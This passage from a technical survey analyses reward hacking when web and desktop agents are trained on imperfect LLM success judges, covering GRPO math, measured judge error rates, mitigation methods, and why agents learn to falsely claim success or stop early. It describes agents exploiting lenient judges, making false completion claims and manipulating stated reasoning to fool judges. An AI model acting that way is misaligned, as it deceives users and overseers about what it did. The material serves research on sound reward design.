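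The two assumptions give similar results under weak optimization, but their results differ by more than 30 points under strong optimization. A developer can therefore learn little from a short training run about which assumption holds.

Real judges probably fall in between. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, the acceptance rate barely changed, which fits errors that depend on what an answer contains. Xin (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, scored by rule-based programs, in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so by a standard survey-sampling formula, eight answers carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin notes that some problems may produce more errors than others, so the correlation doesn't prove that an answer's content determines the verdict.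 But it does undermine the common argument that errors cancel out within a group.

Even random reward errors can lower accuracy when training is finite. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with errors injected into the rewards. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances. The differences are small, but they suggest that accepting failures does more harm than rejecting successes at the same rate.

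### How true success can fall

If an ideal optimizer never gets worse while $s$ exceeds $f$, the drop from 82% to 70% in Choudhury's household agent needs another explanation. One possibility is that the agent learns a habit on tasks it can't do and then applies it to tasks it can do.

Consider a GRPO group of eight runs on a task that is too hard for the agent. All eight fail, and the judge wrongly accepts one that ends with a confident claim of success. The mean score is 1/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac78} \approx 0.33$, so the accepted run gets an advantage of

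$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.33} \approx 2.65,$$

and each of the others about −0.38. As with the earlier group of four runs, a sound checker would have left nothing to learn here. With the judge's mistake, the policy's only lesson from this task is to imitate the false claim. On an easy task where seven runs succeed and one fails, each success gets an advantage of just 0.38. The single false success therefore receives as large a total push as seven real successes.

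When every run in a group fails, the judge may still often accept at least one. If it accepts each failure independently with 5% probability, this happens in about a third of all-failure groups of eight. At 20%, it happens in 83% of them.

The policy uses the same parameters for hard and easy tasks, so what it learns on one kind can change its behaviour on the other. In an invented example of how this lowers success, half the tasks are easy and half are impossible for the agent. The judge accepts 95% of true successes, 5% of failures that the agent admits and 50% of failures that it presents as successes. The agent can either check its work and admit failure, or skip the check and always claim success.

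| | Checks and admits failure | Skips the check and claims success |
|---|---|---|
| True success on easy tasks | 80% | 50% |
| Average reward on easy tasks | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| True success on impossible tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward on impossible tasks | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| True success overall | 40% | 25% |
| Average reward overall | 0.41 | 0.61 |

A policy that maximized reward would check its work on the easy tasks, where checking earns slightly more, and make false claims only on the impossible ones. True success would stay at 40%. But if training instils one habit for all tasks, that habit will be making false claims, because they earn much more on the impossible tasks, and true success will fall to 25%. In both cases, the judge accepts real successes more often than failures.

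The other candidate is a false-acceptance rate that rises during training. For the ideal solution above, the effect of slightly stronger optimization on true success $T$ is

$$\frac{dT}{d(1/\lambda)} = T(1-T)\,(s - f),$$

where $s$ and $f$ are now the judge's rates on the *current* policy's runs. True success starts to fall as soon as the judge accepts current failures more often than current successes, even if it did the reverse when someone tested it before training.

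Suppose a judge accepts true successes with probability 0.95, ordinary failures with probability 0.2, and one peculiar kind of failure with probability 0.99, perhaps a booking that ends on a convincing confirmation page. In the starting agent's runs, 30% are true successes and only one in a thousand is the peculiar failure. A review of 100 runs would probably miss the peculiar failure and measure a false-acceptance rate of about 20%. If verdicts are drawn at random with these probabilities, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 raises true success to 99%. At 0.01 true success is only 85%, and at 0.005 it is 9%, because the peculiar failure replaces it. The average reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with a graded score, and it appears here because the probability of acceptance acts like a graded score.

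Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured such a shift for text answers. They split the answers a policy produced during training into supported ones, in which every word choice had support in the reward model's training data, and unsupported ones, in which at least one did not. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training, so the reward model became less reliable because training moved the policy toward them. These errors are in ranking pairs of answers and don't translate directly into false-acceptance rates for agents.

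Actual GRPO can also depart from the ideal solution within a single task. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training without a penalty converges on whichever of the equally good behaviours was most common at the start. If a judge's verdicts are fixed, its false successes receive the same reward as real ones, so training can converge on them too. An agent that books hotels correctly by many routes, but fails in one stereotyped way that the judge accepts, could end up with the stereotyped failure. The precision limit is therefore an estimate of where optimization leads, and a particular training run might finish above or below it.

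### Penalizing distance and stopping early

The most common safeguard in the training objective is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model's errors are better known. In the yes-or-no model with fixed verdicts, however, the penalty changes how many runs the judge accepts but not the proportion of them that are false successes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, true success in the main example stops at 57% instead of 67%, and a third of the accepted runs are still false successes.

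Training can also produce false successes without moving far from the starting policy. If the judge accepts 42.5% of runs at the start, the policy can shift to one whose every run is accepted with a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.425$, or about 0.86, compared with the roughly 10 that Gao and colleagues reached using best-of-*n*. A penalty strong enough to prevent this small change would also prevent most of the real improvement, because real and false successes become more probable by the same factor. Gao and colleagues similarly note that, for text, a small but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour with little KL divergence.

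In their experiments, the penalty produced higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. Its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Stopping training early helps when success peaks and then declines. Choudhury would have kept the better agent if he had stopped at the peak. He could locate the peak because the game reports success, whereas a developer without a checker sees only the rising reward. Where success rises towards a limit without a peak, as in the fixed-verdict model, stopping early loses some of the gain. It also could not have helped the robot arm of Gumbsch and colleagues, which never succeeded during training.

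Dai and colleagues object that a KL penalty discourages all movement, even into regions where the reward model is accurate. Their alternative assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported word choices and leaves the others unchanged. On text, it outperformed the methods they compared it with. Live websites constantly produce pages that never appeared in the reward model's data, so applying the method to a web agent would require deciding which actions count as supported on those pages.

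### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the judge errs, it seems natural to adjust the reward accordingly. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried this with desktop agents. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, received the instruction and the final screenshot and answered yes or no. They replaced its verdict $\tilde r$ with

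$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{s - f}.$$

For $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.2$, an accepted run gets a reward of 1.07 and a rejected run gets −0.27. Averaged over the judge's errors, the reward is then 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, as with a perfect checker.

To estimate the two rates, Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of three operating systems. They reserved 20 tasks per application, with correctly labeled outcomes, for calibration. They trained the agent, UI-TARS, on the other 40 and on task descriptions from three existing datasets. They used PPO, which is related to GRPO but is older and uses a second network to estimate expected reward.

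| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one model for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected rewards, one model for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, one model per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards, one model per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With a separate model for each operating system, agents trained on the corrected reward had success rates averaging 12.6 percentage points higher than the untrained agent and 5.1 points higher than agents trained on the raw verdicts. With a single model for all three systems, the advantage over raw verdicts was only 1.6 points. Each configuration has only one reported success rate, without error bars, so the smaller difference in particular could be chance.

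It isn't obvious why the correction should help. Constant error rates amount to the random label noise discussed earlier, which slows learning but doesn't change the ranking of policies. The raw update therefore points in the right direction on average, and the correction only rescales and shifts the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which Sumyk and Kosovan build on, proposes a correction that needs only the false-rejection rate. It weights accepted runs by $1-s$ and rejected runs by $-s$, which amounts to subtracting the constant $s$ from every verdict. Rescaling and shifting can matter in practice because PPO is sensitive to reward scale, and because Sumyk and Kosovan discount later rewards, so a negative reward counts for less in a longer run. But a gain of this kind comes from tuning and doesn't show that the correction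 removed a bias towards false successes.

Under GRPO even that effect vanishes. Write the corrected reward as $\hat r = c\,\tilde r + k$, with $c = 1/(s-f)$ and $k = -f/(s-f)$. The group's mean becomes $c\mu + k$ and its standard deviation $c\sigma$, so for $s > f$ the advantage is

$$\frac{(c\,\tilde r + k) - (c\mu + k)}{c\sigma} = \frac{\tilde r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

exactly as before. In the group of eight failed runs, the accepted run would score 1.07 and the others −0.27, but their advantages would again be 2.65 and −0.38. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes no practical difference.) A correction could alter GRPO's updates only if it used different error rates for different runs within the same group.

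Exploitation depends on these differences, which the formula ignores. With the measured rate of 20%, the convincing failure that the judge accepts 99% of the time gets an average corrected reward of (0.99 − 0.2)/0.75, or 1.05. A real success averages 1, so the corrected reward still favours the failure. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that error rates may change as the agent improves and visits different screens, and suggest estimating them separately by type of task or application. That would account for differences between tasks, but not for an agent learning to fail more convincingly on the same task.

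### Discounting doubtful verdicts

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) look at individual verdicts instead of average error rates. They assume that reward hacking often arises when an error flips the sign of an advantage, so that training reinforces an answer it should discourage. This happened with Run B in the hotel example, which got a positive advantage for the wrong dates.

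Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change before a given sign flipped. Many reward models compute a list of numerical features $h$ for an answer and then take a weighted sum of them as the score. Ono and colleagues consider small changes to these weights. If $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$ (here simply its score minus the group's average), $h_j$ its features and $\bar h$ the group's average features, the smallest change that can flip the sign has size

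$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

An answer with unusual features and a score close to the average has a small $\Delta_j$, which means the sign of its advantage could easily flip. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold set from the current batch. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an answer with $\Delta_j = 0.4$ keeps 75% of its advantage. An answer with $\Delta_j = 0.05$ gets a factor of −1, which reverses the sign of its advantage, because Ono and colleagues don't cut the factor off at zero.

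SignCert-PO was tested on summarization and on general instructions, with a larger gold model as the measure of quality. In most settings it had a higher win rate than the alternatives, which included ordinary training, an ensemble of reward models and the method of Dai and colleagues. It needs only one reward model and none of that model's training data.

Using this method for agents would require access to the reward model's internal features and a graded score. WebRL's classifier could in principle supply both, if training used the margin between "YES" and "NO" instead of the final answer. A yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4.1 through an online service supplies neither. The method can also miss verdicts that are wrong but not fragile. If a reward model has learned that a confirmation page always means success, it may score a wrong booking as a success by a wide margin. Small changes to the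 model's weights then won't flip the sign of the booking's advantage, so the false success keeps nearly all of that advantage.

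## Why do success judges accept runs that failed?

An agent can exploit a judge that reliably accepts a particular kind of failure. Judges of web and computer tasks often accept two kinds. In one, the agent says it has finished when it hasn't, and the judge accepts the claim. In the other, the agent visits the right pages and acts sensibly, but overlooks a constraint or skips a save or confirmation step.

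### False claims and near misses

Suppose the agent in the hotel booking example has to book a double room from 14 to 16 May, with breakfast, but can't enter the dates because the calendar keeps resetting. The last screenshot shows two empty date fields. The agent nevertheless ends with a *false claim*, "I have booked your double room for 14 to 16 May, breakfast included." A judge that relies on this message will accept the run, while one that compares it with the last screenshot will reject it.

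Suppose the agent enters the right dates, chooses the breakfast rate, fills in the guest's name and stops at a page headed "Review your booking". It correctly reports the hotel, dates and price, but it never pressed "confirm", so the hotel has no reservation. Every page in the record also occurs in a successful booking, and every sentence the agent wrote may be true. This is a *near miss*, as is a completed booking at the room-only rate. In many failed runs, the agent claims success after a near miss.

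*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake by a GPT-4o judge. In one run, a user of business software asked for a search filter for a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active, and the judge repeated the claim in its explanation. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped there, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

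An agent can make a false claim of success without intending to mislead, because it has no reason to report an error it hasn't noticed. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents take over desktop tasks just after a mistake and used a model to check whether their next output acknowledged it. GPT-5.1 acknowledged the mistake in 33.9% of cases and Qwen3-VL-Plus in 65.4%.

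### How often judges accept failures

The broadest measurements come from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from the one behind SEAgent. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for live websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. Other annotators screened out the ambiguous or impossible ones, which left about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted them. An automatic filter removed runs ruined by blocked sites or crashes, leaving 1,128. Three people independently labelled each run a success or a failure after reading every screenshot, action and line of reasoning. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers settled the others. The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, so the final set has 1,019 runs, with 440 successes and 579 failures.

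The labelling rule counts a run as a failure if the agent gives a correct answer that it did not obtain or verify in the environment. An agent that states the price of breakfast from memory fails even if the price is right. The judges' instructions contain the same rule, but it requires more than giving the user what they wanted, so some of the failed runs that judges accepted may have contained correct answers that the agent hadn't checked.

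Sun and colleagues tested 27 language and vision-language models as judges. Each judge received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. It then answered "success" or "fail". *Success recall* is the share of true successes that a judge accepts. *Fail recall* is the share of failures that it rejects, so the false-acceptance rate is 100% minus fail recall. The table gives results for six of the judges, on all runs and on a hard subset.

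| Judge | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures accepted, all runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures accepted, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 66.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.8% | 40.1% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

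Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%. The weaker judges recognized successful runs at least as well, but they accepted more of the failed ones. A few judges, such as GPT-5.2, instead rejected many successful runs.

Qwen3-VL-8B was also the untuned judge that led to reward hacking in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. They used a different prompt and inputs, so the 40% rate doesn't apply exactly, but a judge this lenient would accept many failures that an agent could exploit.

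Accepting an incomplete task as a success accounts for two-thirds of the judges' errors. It is the most common error for each of the 27 judges and makes up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. Wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Part of this imbalance exists because the set has more failures than successes. After correction for that, the judges were still about 2.3 times as likely to misjudge a failure as they were to misjudge a success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, describes the same tendency in judges of robot tasks.

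The incomplete-task category includes both false claims and near misses, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show which is more common. Sun and colleagues describe a typical case as a run that stops short and claims completion. But an omission is hard to detect even when the agent doesn't claim completion, because no screenshot shows a skipped click. The judge has to infer from the instruction which page should have come next and notice that it is missing.

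Judges also accept failed runs in which later steps hide an earlier error. In one spreadsheet run, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source figures were visibly nonzero. In a run with a drawing program, the agent repeatedly failed to insert an image correctly, but it saved the file successfully at the end, which made the faulty drawing look finished.

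### The hard cases

Sun and colleagues built the hard subset mostly from runs the annotators had disagreed on. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, corrected 18 labels and kept 284 runs, of which 30% were successes and 70% failures. Many of the failed runs have records that read like those of completed tasks. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, fell to 69.7% accuracy, the same score a judge would get by always answering "fail". The average judge scored 52%.

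The comparison with an always-fail judge slightly understates Claude Opus 4.8's usefulness, because a judge that rejects everything gives an agent nothing to learn from. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 70% of the hard successes and 30% of the hard failures, so its verdicts still help tell them apart. Qwen3-VL-8B accepts all of the successes and 92% of the failures, so it barely distinguishes between them.

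The subset is unrepresentative by design, so its figures don't predict a judge's error rate on an ordinary agent's runs. They may be a better guide to the error rate late in training, when the agent's remaining failures should increasingly look like successes to the judge.

The earlier formula for a judge with fixed verdicts gives a rough estimate of how much these errors limit training. It caps the agent's true success rate at the judge's precision on the starting agent's runs. For an agent that starts at 30% success, the error rates on all runs imply a limit of 78% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and 52% with Qwen3-VL-8B. The error rates on hard runs imply limits of 50% and 32%, so training on Qwen3-VL-8B's verdicts would raise the agent's success rate by at most two percentage points.

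A more accurate judge can also make a worse reward. GPT-5.2 is about six points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 on all runs, but its limit is slightly higher, at 80%, because it accepts fewer failures. On hard runs, GPT-5.2 has the lower limit, at only 36%.

### Web tasks and the errors of checkers

*AgentRewardBench* is older and covers only web tasks, but it compares judges and task checkers against the same human labels. Experts labelled 1,302 runs on five benchmarks by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached 69.8% when given the agent's reasoning and actions and the final page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements.

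Those judges are from 2025, and the strongest models have improved since. The recall figures in *OSReward* imply a precision of about 86% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 70% for GPT-4o, similar to GPT-4o's precision in *AgentRewardBench*. That similarity is partly coincidence, because precision depends on what share of runs succeed. Within *AgentRewardBench*, the GPT-4o judge's precision on business software tasks was 94.6% for simple tasks and 63.0% for longer ones.

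The table compares expert labels with the GPT-4o judge and the official checkers on tasks from WebArena.

| Agent | Success rate by experts | By the GPT-4o judge | By the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated every agent, but by different amounts. It overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by only 8, so it ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher even though GPT-4o succeeded more often. Its errors evidently depended on how an agent behaved or which tasks it failed.

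The checkers erred in the opposite direction, often rejecting runs that had succeeded. Across all five benchmarks, their precision was 83.8%, higher than any judge's, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the checker accepts only the exact string "Acadia National Park", not a full sentence containing it. This strictness was uneven enough that the WebArena checkers also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

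A strict checker also makes a judge look more lenient than it is, because the checker rejects some real successes that the judge correctly accepts. The main results of *OSReward* avoid this problem by using human labels, but Sun and colleagues also ran an additional test that compared eight judges with OSWorld's checkers. In 88% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a run that the checker rejected. Wan and colleagues' review suggested that OSWorld's checkers are wrong on roughly 5% of runs, so faulty rules probably explain some of these disagreements but not most of them.

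The same comparison suggests that long runs are harder to judge. The judges' false-acceptance rate against the checkers rose from 20% to 37% on runs of more than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the limit of five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm that the agent completed a long task. In a long booking run, the page with the chosen dates might appear 20 steps before the end.

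### What the verdict depends on

To find out which evidence the judges use, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time and reran the judges.

| Change | Effect on average accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No reasoning text, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
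| No reasoning or action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, judged again with random sampling | Almost none | 6–9% |

Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no consistent trend. Changing the screenshots flipped about as many verdicts as rerunning the same judge did, but removing the text flipped far more.

Every judge in these tests still had at least one screenshot, so the tests don't show that judges could do without images. When Lù and colleagues removed the page altogether, a GPT-4o mini judge kept most of its performance. With only the agent's reasoning and actions, it had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 73.9%, compared with 64.5% and 78.3% when it also received the final screenshot.

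Judges have good reason to rely on text, because the action record preserves details that a few final screenshots can't, such as the dates the agent typed into the hotel's form many pages earlier. Removing the text caused an average loss of 7.2 points, and the loss on web tasks was several times as large.

But the text also contains the agent's own account of events. An entry such as "click 14 May" records an attempt, which may have failed, while "the dates are now set" is the agent's interpretation of the result. If the agent misreads the page, the judge can repeat the mistake. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was told to open the product in the second row and second column of a shop page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed.

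Sun and colleagues attribute the judges' leniency to this reliance on text. Their input tests show that the text strongly affects verdicts, but accuracy and flipped verdicts alone don't show whether it makes judges accept more failures. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Changing only a web agent's stated reasoning raised judges' false-acceptance rates, and warning the judges reduced the effect without removing it. Most judges in *OSReward* were also lenient, even though their prompt warned that the history may wrongly claim success and that listed actions may not have worked.

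More deliberation also helps little when judges are already good. Extra reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 0.4. A majority vote among the three best judges scored about one point higher than the best of them alone.

### Why removing the text is no easy remedy

Hiding the agent's account from the judge could prevent some false acceptances, but not all. Removing all of the text would lower the judge's accuracy too much. Removing only the reasoning lowers it by 1.8 points, which might be acceptable if it prevented many false acceptances. But false claims could remain in the action record, because the web agents in *OSReward* end a run with a "stop" action that contains their final answer. If the user asked a question, the judge has to see that answer to assess it. Hiding the agent's words also does little about near misses, where everything the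 agent says may be true.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two well-known judges that read different evidence. The WebVoyager judge reads the final answer and the screenshots but no action history, and it accepts at least 45% of failed runs. WebJudge reads the actions and selected screenshots but not the final answer, which the agent may have made up, and it accepts at least 22% of failed runs. The comparison favours omitting the answer, but WebJudge also uses a different model (o4-mini instead of GPT-4o) and filters its screenshots, so the omission may not explain the difference.

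Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, keeps all the text and tries to check it against the images. It first writes a list of success criteria from the instruction alone, before it receives the run. For the hotel, these might be the dates, the room type, the breakfast and the confirmation. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run twice, once without the screenshots and once with them. Where the agent's claims and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots take precedence. This addresses near misses as well as false claims, since a booking that stopped at the review page would have no screenshot showing the confirmation.

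Rosset and colleagues report that the Universal Verifier accepts 1–8% of failed runs. They attribute this low rate to their design choices taken together, but the underlying model, GPT-5.2, may also contribute. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 accepted only 7.8% of the failures in *OSReward*, though it also rejected 27% of the successes. The researchers refined the verifier's design over 32 experiments by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so it could perform worse on unfamiliar runs.

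Their approach suggests a way to reconcile two findings. Sun and colleagues found that extra screenshots hardly help, whereas Rosset and colleagues found that judges miss important evidence if they inspect only part of a long run. Adding images to a single prompt may help little unless something directs the judge to the one that matters.

A judge can also learn to work without the text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that receives only the instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step. It reached 84.7% accuracy on their own benchmark, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. So the 7.2-point loss in *OSReward* comes from taking text away from judges that normally use it and leaving them only a few screenshots. It is not a general limit on judging from images.

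Most of the public data that Song and colleagues used consisted of successful demonstrations, so they had to create failures. They had GPT-5.2 write new instructions that suited the programs on the screen but didn't match what the user had done. For example, a recording of a booking for 14 May might get an instruction to book 21 May. These examples are good practice for detecting missed constraints, but they may not prepare a judge for an agent that has learned to leave the screen looking as if the task succeeded. A judge that receives only video also can't assess an answer that appears only in the agent's closing message.

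### Training judges to reject false successes

Sun and colleagues used their findings to train two judges, called OS-Shepherd, from Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used labels from other models. Several strong models judged each run, and the run entered the training set only if their verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of the runs passed. The training set contained about 96,600 examples from 70,000 runs, 59% of them successes. Each example included an explanation written by one of the judges that agreed with the label.

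In the first of two training stages, the models learned to imitate these explanations and verdicts. In the second, Sun and colleagues used GRPO on about 3,100 runs. Most were false successes that the model misjudged in its standard answer but sometimes judged correctly when sampled repeatedly. The model produced eight verdicts for each run. Each verdict earned 1 point if it matched the label, 0.1 if it was wrong but in the right format, and nothing otherwise.

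| Judge | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures accepted, all runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures accepted, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 98.9% | 40.1% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 92.4% | 25.5% | 83.7% | 63.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 13.8% | 68.6% | 39.9% |

The smaller model's false-acceptance rate fell by about two-thirds on all runs and by half on the hard ones, partly because the model became stricter. On hard runs, it rejects 34% of real successes after training, compared with 2% before. The average of its success recall and fail recall on those runs rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage hardly improved the model's ability to tell successes from failures, and mainly replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

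That trade-off can be good for a reward. For an agent that starts at 30% success, replacing the untrained 9B judge with the trained one raises the fixed-verdict limit from 51% to 73% if the error rates on all runs apply, and from 33% to 40% if the rates on hard runs apply. But strictness does harm if the wrong rejections follow a pattern. For example, a judge that tends to reject successes reached by an unusual route will train the agent to avoid such routes.

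The labels can also be wrong even when the judges nearly all agree. Sun and colleagues found that judges tend to err on the same hard runs. If all the labelling judges accept a failed run, it enters the training set as a success, and OS-Shepherd learns to accept it. The filter also removes many of the doubtful runs that a judge most needs to practise on. Despite these problems, the reduced leniency carried over to runs from OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, none of which were in the training data. Measured against those benchmarks' checkers, the OS-Shepherd models were the best open judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld and close to the leading commercial models on WebArena.

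Sun and colleagues don't report training any agent on OS-Shepherd's verdicts. They estimate that the 51,200 verdicts needed for a modest training run (200 updates, 16 tasks per update, 16 attempts per task) would cost about $68 with the 9B model and about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. All of the accuracy figures come from runs by agents that had never trained against OS-Shepherd. The 9B model still accepts 14% of the failures in the full set, and nobody has yet measured how quickly such failures would become more common in an agent trained on its verdicts.

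## Why do agents stop early or claim success instead of reporting failure?

Training shapes when an agent ends a run and what it reports, just as it shapes what the agent clicks. When the hotel's calendar keeps resetting, the agent can claim that it made the booking, admit that it couldn't, or keep trying until it runs out of steps. If the judge sometimes accepts false claims, claiming success can easily earn the most reward on average.

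### What each ending earns

In OpenWebRL, the agent can end a run only by calling the "done" action, which includes its final answer to the user. Yang and colleagues use the judge only on runs that end this way.

| How the run ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Done", with an answer that the judge accepts | 1 |
| "Done", with an answer that the judge rejects | 0 |
| "Done", with no answer | 0 |
| The agent runs out of steps | 0 |
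| Repeated format errors | −1 |

An agent that admits failure also submits "done" with an answer. A competent judge will reject that answer because the task isn't done, so the agent gets a reward of 0, the same as if it had run out of steps. An agent that falsely claims success gets 1 whenever the judge accepts the claim. If the judge accepts even a small fraction of false claims, then claiming success gets a higher reward on average than admitting failure or running out of steps.

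As in the earlier groups of failed runs, GRPO strongly reinforces a false claim of success that was accepted and discourages the group's other failed runs, even one that honestly reported the problem. An honest report gets a positive advantage only when another run in the group scores lower, for instance because of format errors. In that case, a run that used up its steps gets the same advantage as the honest run.

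A sound checker would stop rewarding false claims about a booking, but it wouldn't reward admissions of failure either. On factual questions, guessing is still the better strategy under a sound checker, because a guess may be right. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained to answer questions with a search tool, using GRPO and a reward for correctness. Both models had instructions to say "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer. Judging by the published percentages for 80 validation questions, correct answers rose from 33 to 41 with training and wrong ones from 32 to 36, while admissions fell from 15 to 3. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the best search agents mostly learn from this kind of reward, which gives 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

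Finished agents also often claim success falsely. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a desktop agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 OSWorld tasks. It failed 71 of them. It claimed success in 64 of those runs and ran out of steps in six, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent had an action for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, but then reported it as done.

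When, in a separate stage before each run, the same model investigated whether the task was feasible, it refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the feasible ones. So inability to recognise failure probably isn't the whole explanation. But Kumar and colleagues did no training, and their result doesn't show whether a learned reward, or any reward, produced the false claims. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so many of these claims came after long runs, not from stopping early.

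### When an early claim pays

A judge that scores whole runs gives the same reward of 1 after five steps as after fourteen, so an agent needs a further incentive to stop early. One such incentive is discounting, which many reinforcement learning methods use to make later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 1 is worth $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ after five steps and $0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$ after fourteen.

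Let $q_5$ be the chance that the judge accepts a claim after five steps, and $q_{14}$ the chance that it accepts a full attempt of fourteen. The early claim pays better if

$$\frac{q_5}{q_{14}} > 0.95^{9} \approx 0.63.$$

If the judge accepts 60% of full attempts, an early claim needs a 38% chance of acceptance to earn more expected reward. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B judge accepted 40% of failed runs, so an agent with a judge that lenient could earn more by skipping most of the work. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early claim would need a 55% chance. OpenWebRL's reward has no discount, but Sumyk and Kosovan discounted later rewards when they trained desktop agents.

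### Rewards that accumulate at every step

Rewards learned from demonstrations can create a similar bias even when the agent makes no false claim. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator usually gives each step a score $D$ between 0 and 1, with higher scores for steps that more closely resemble a demonstration. The agent receives a reward computed from $D$ at every step and, in the usual setup, nothing after the run ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of this reward can matter more than what the discriminator has learned.

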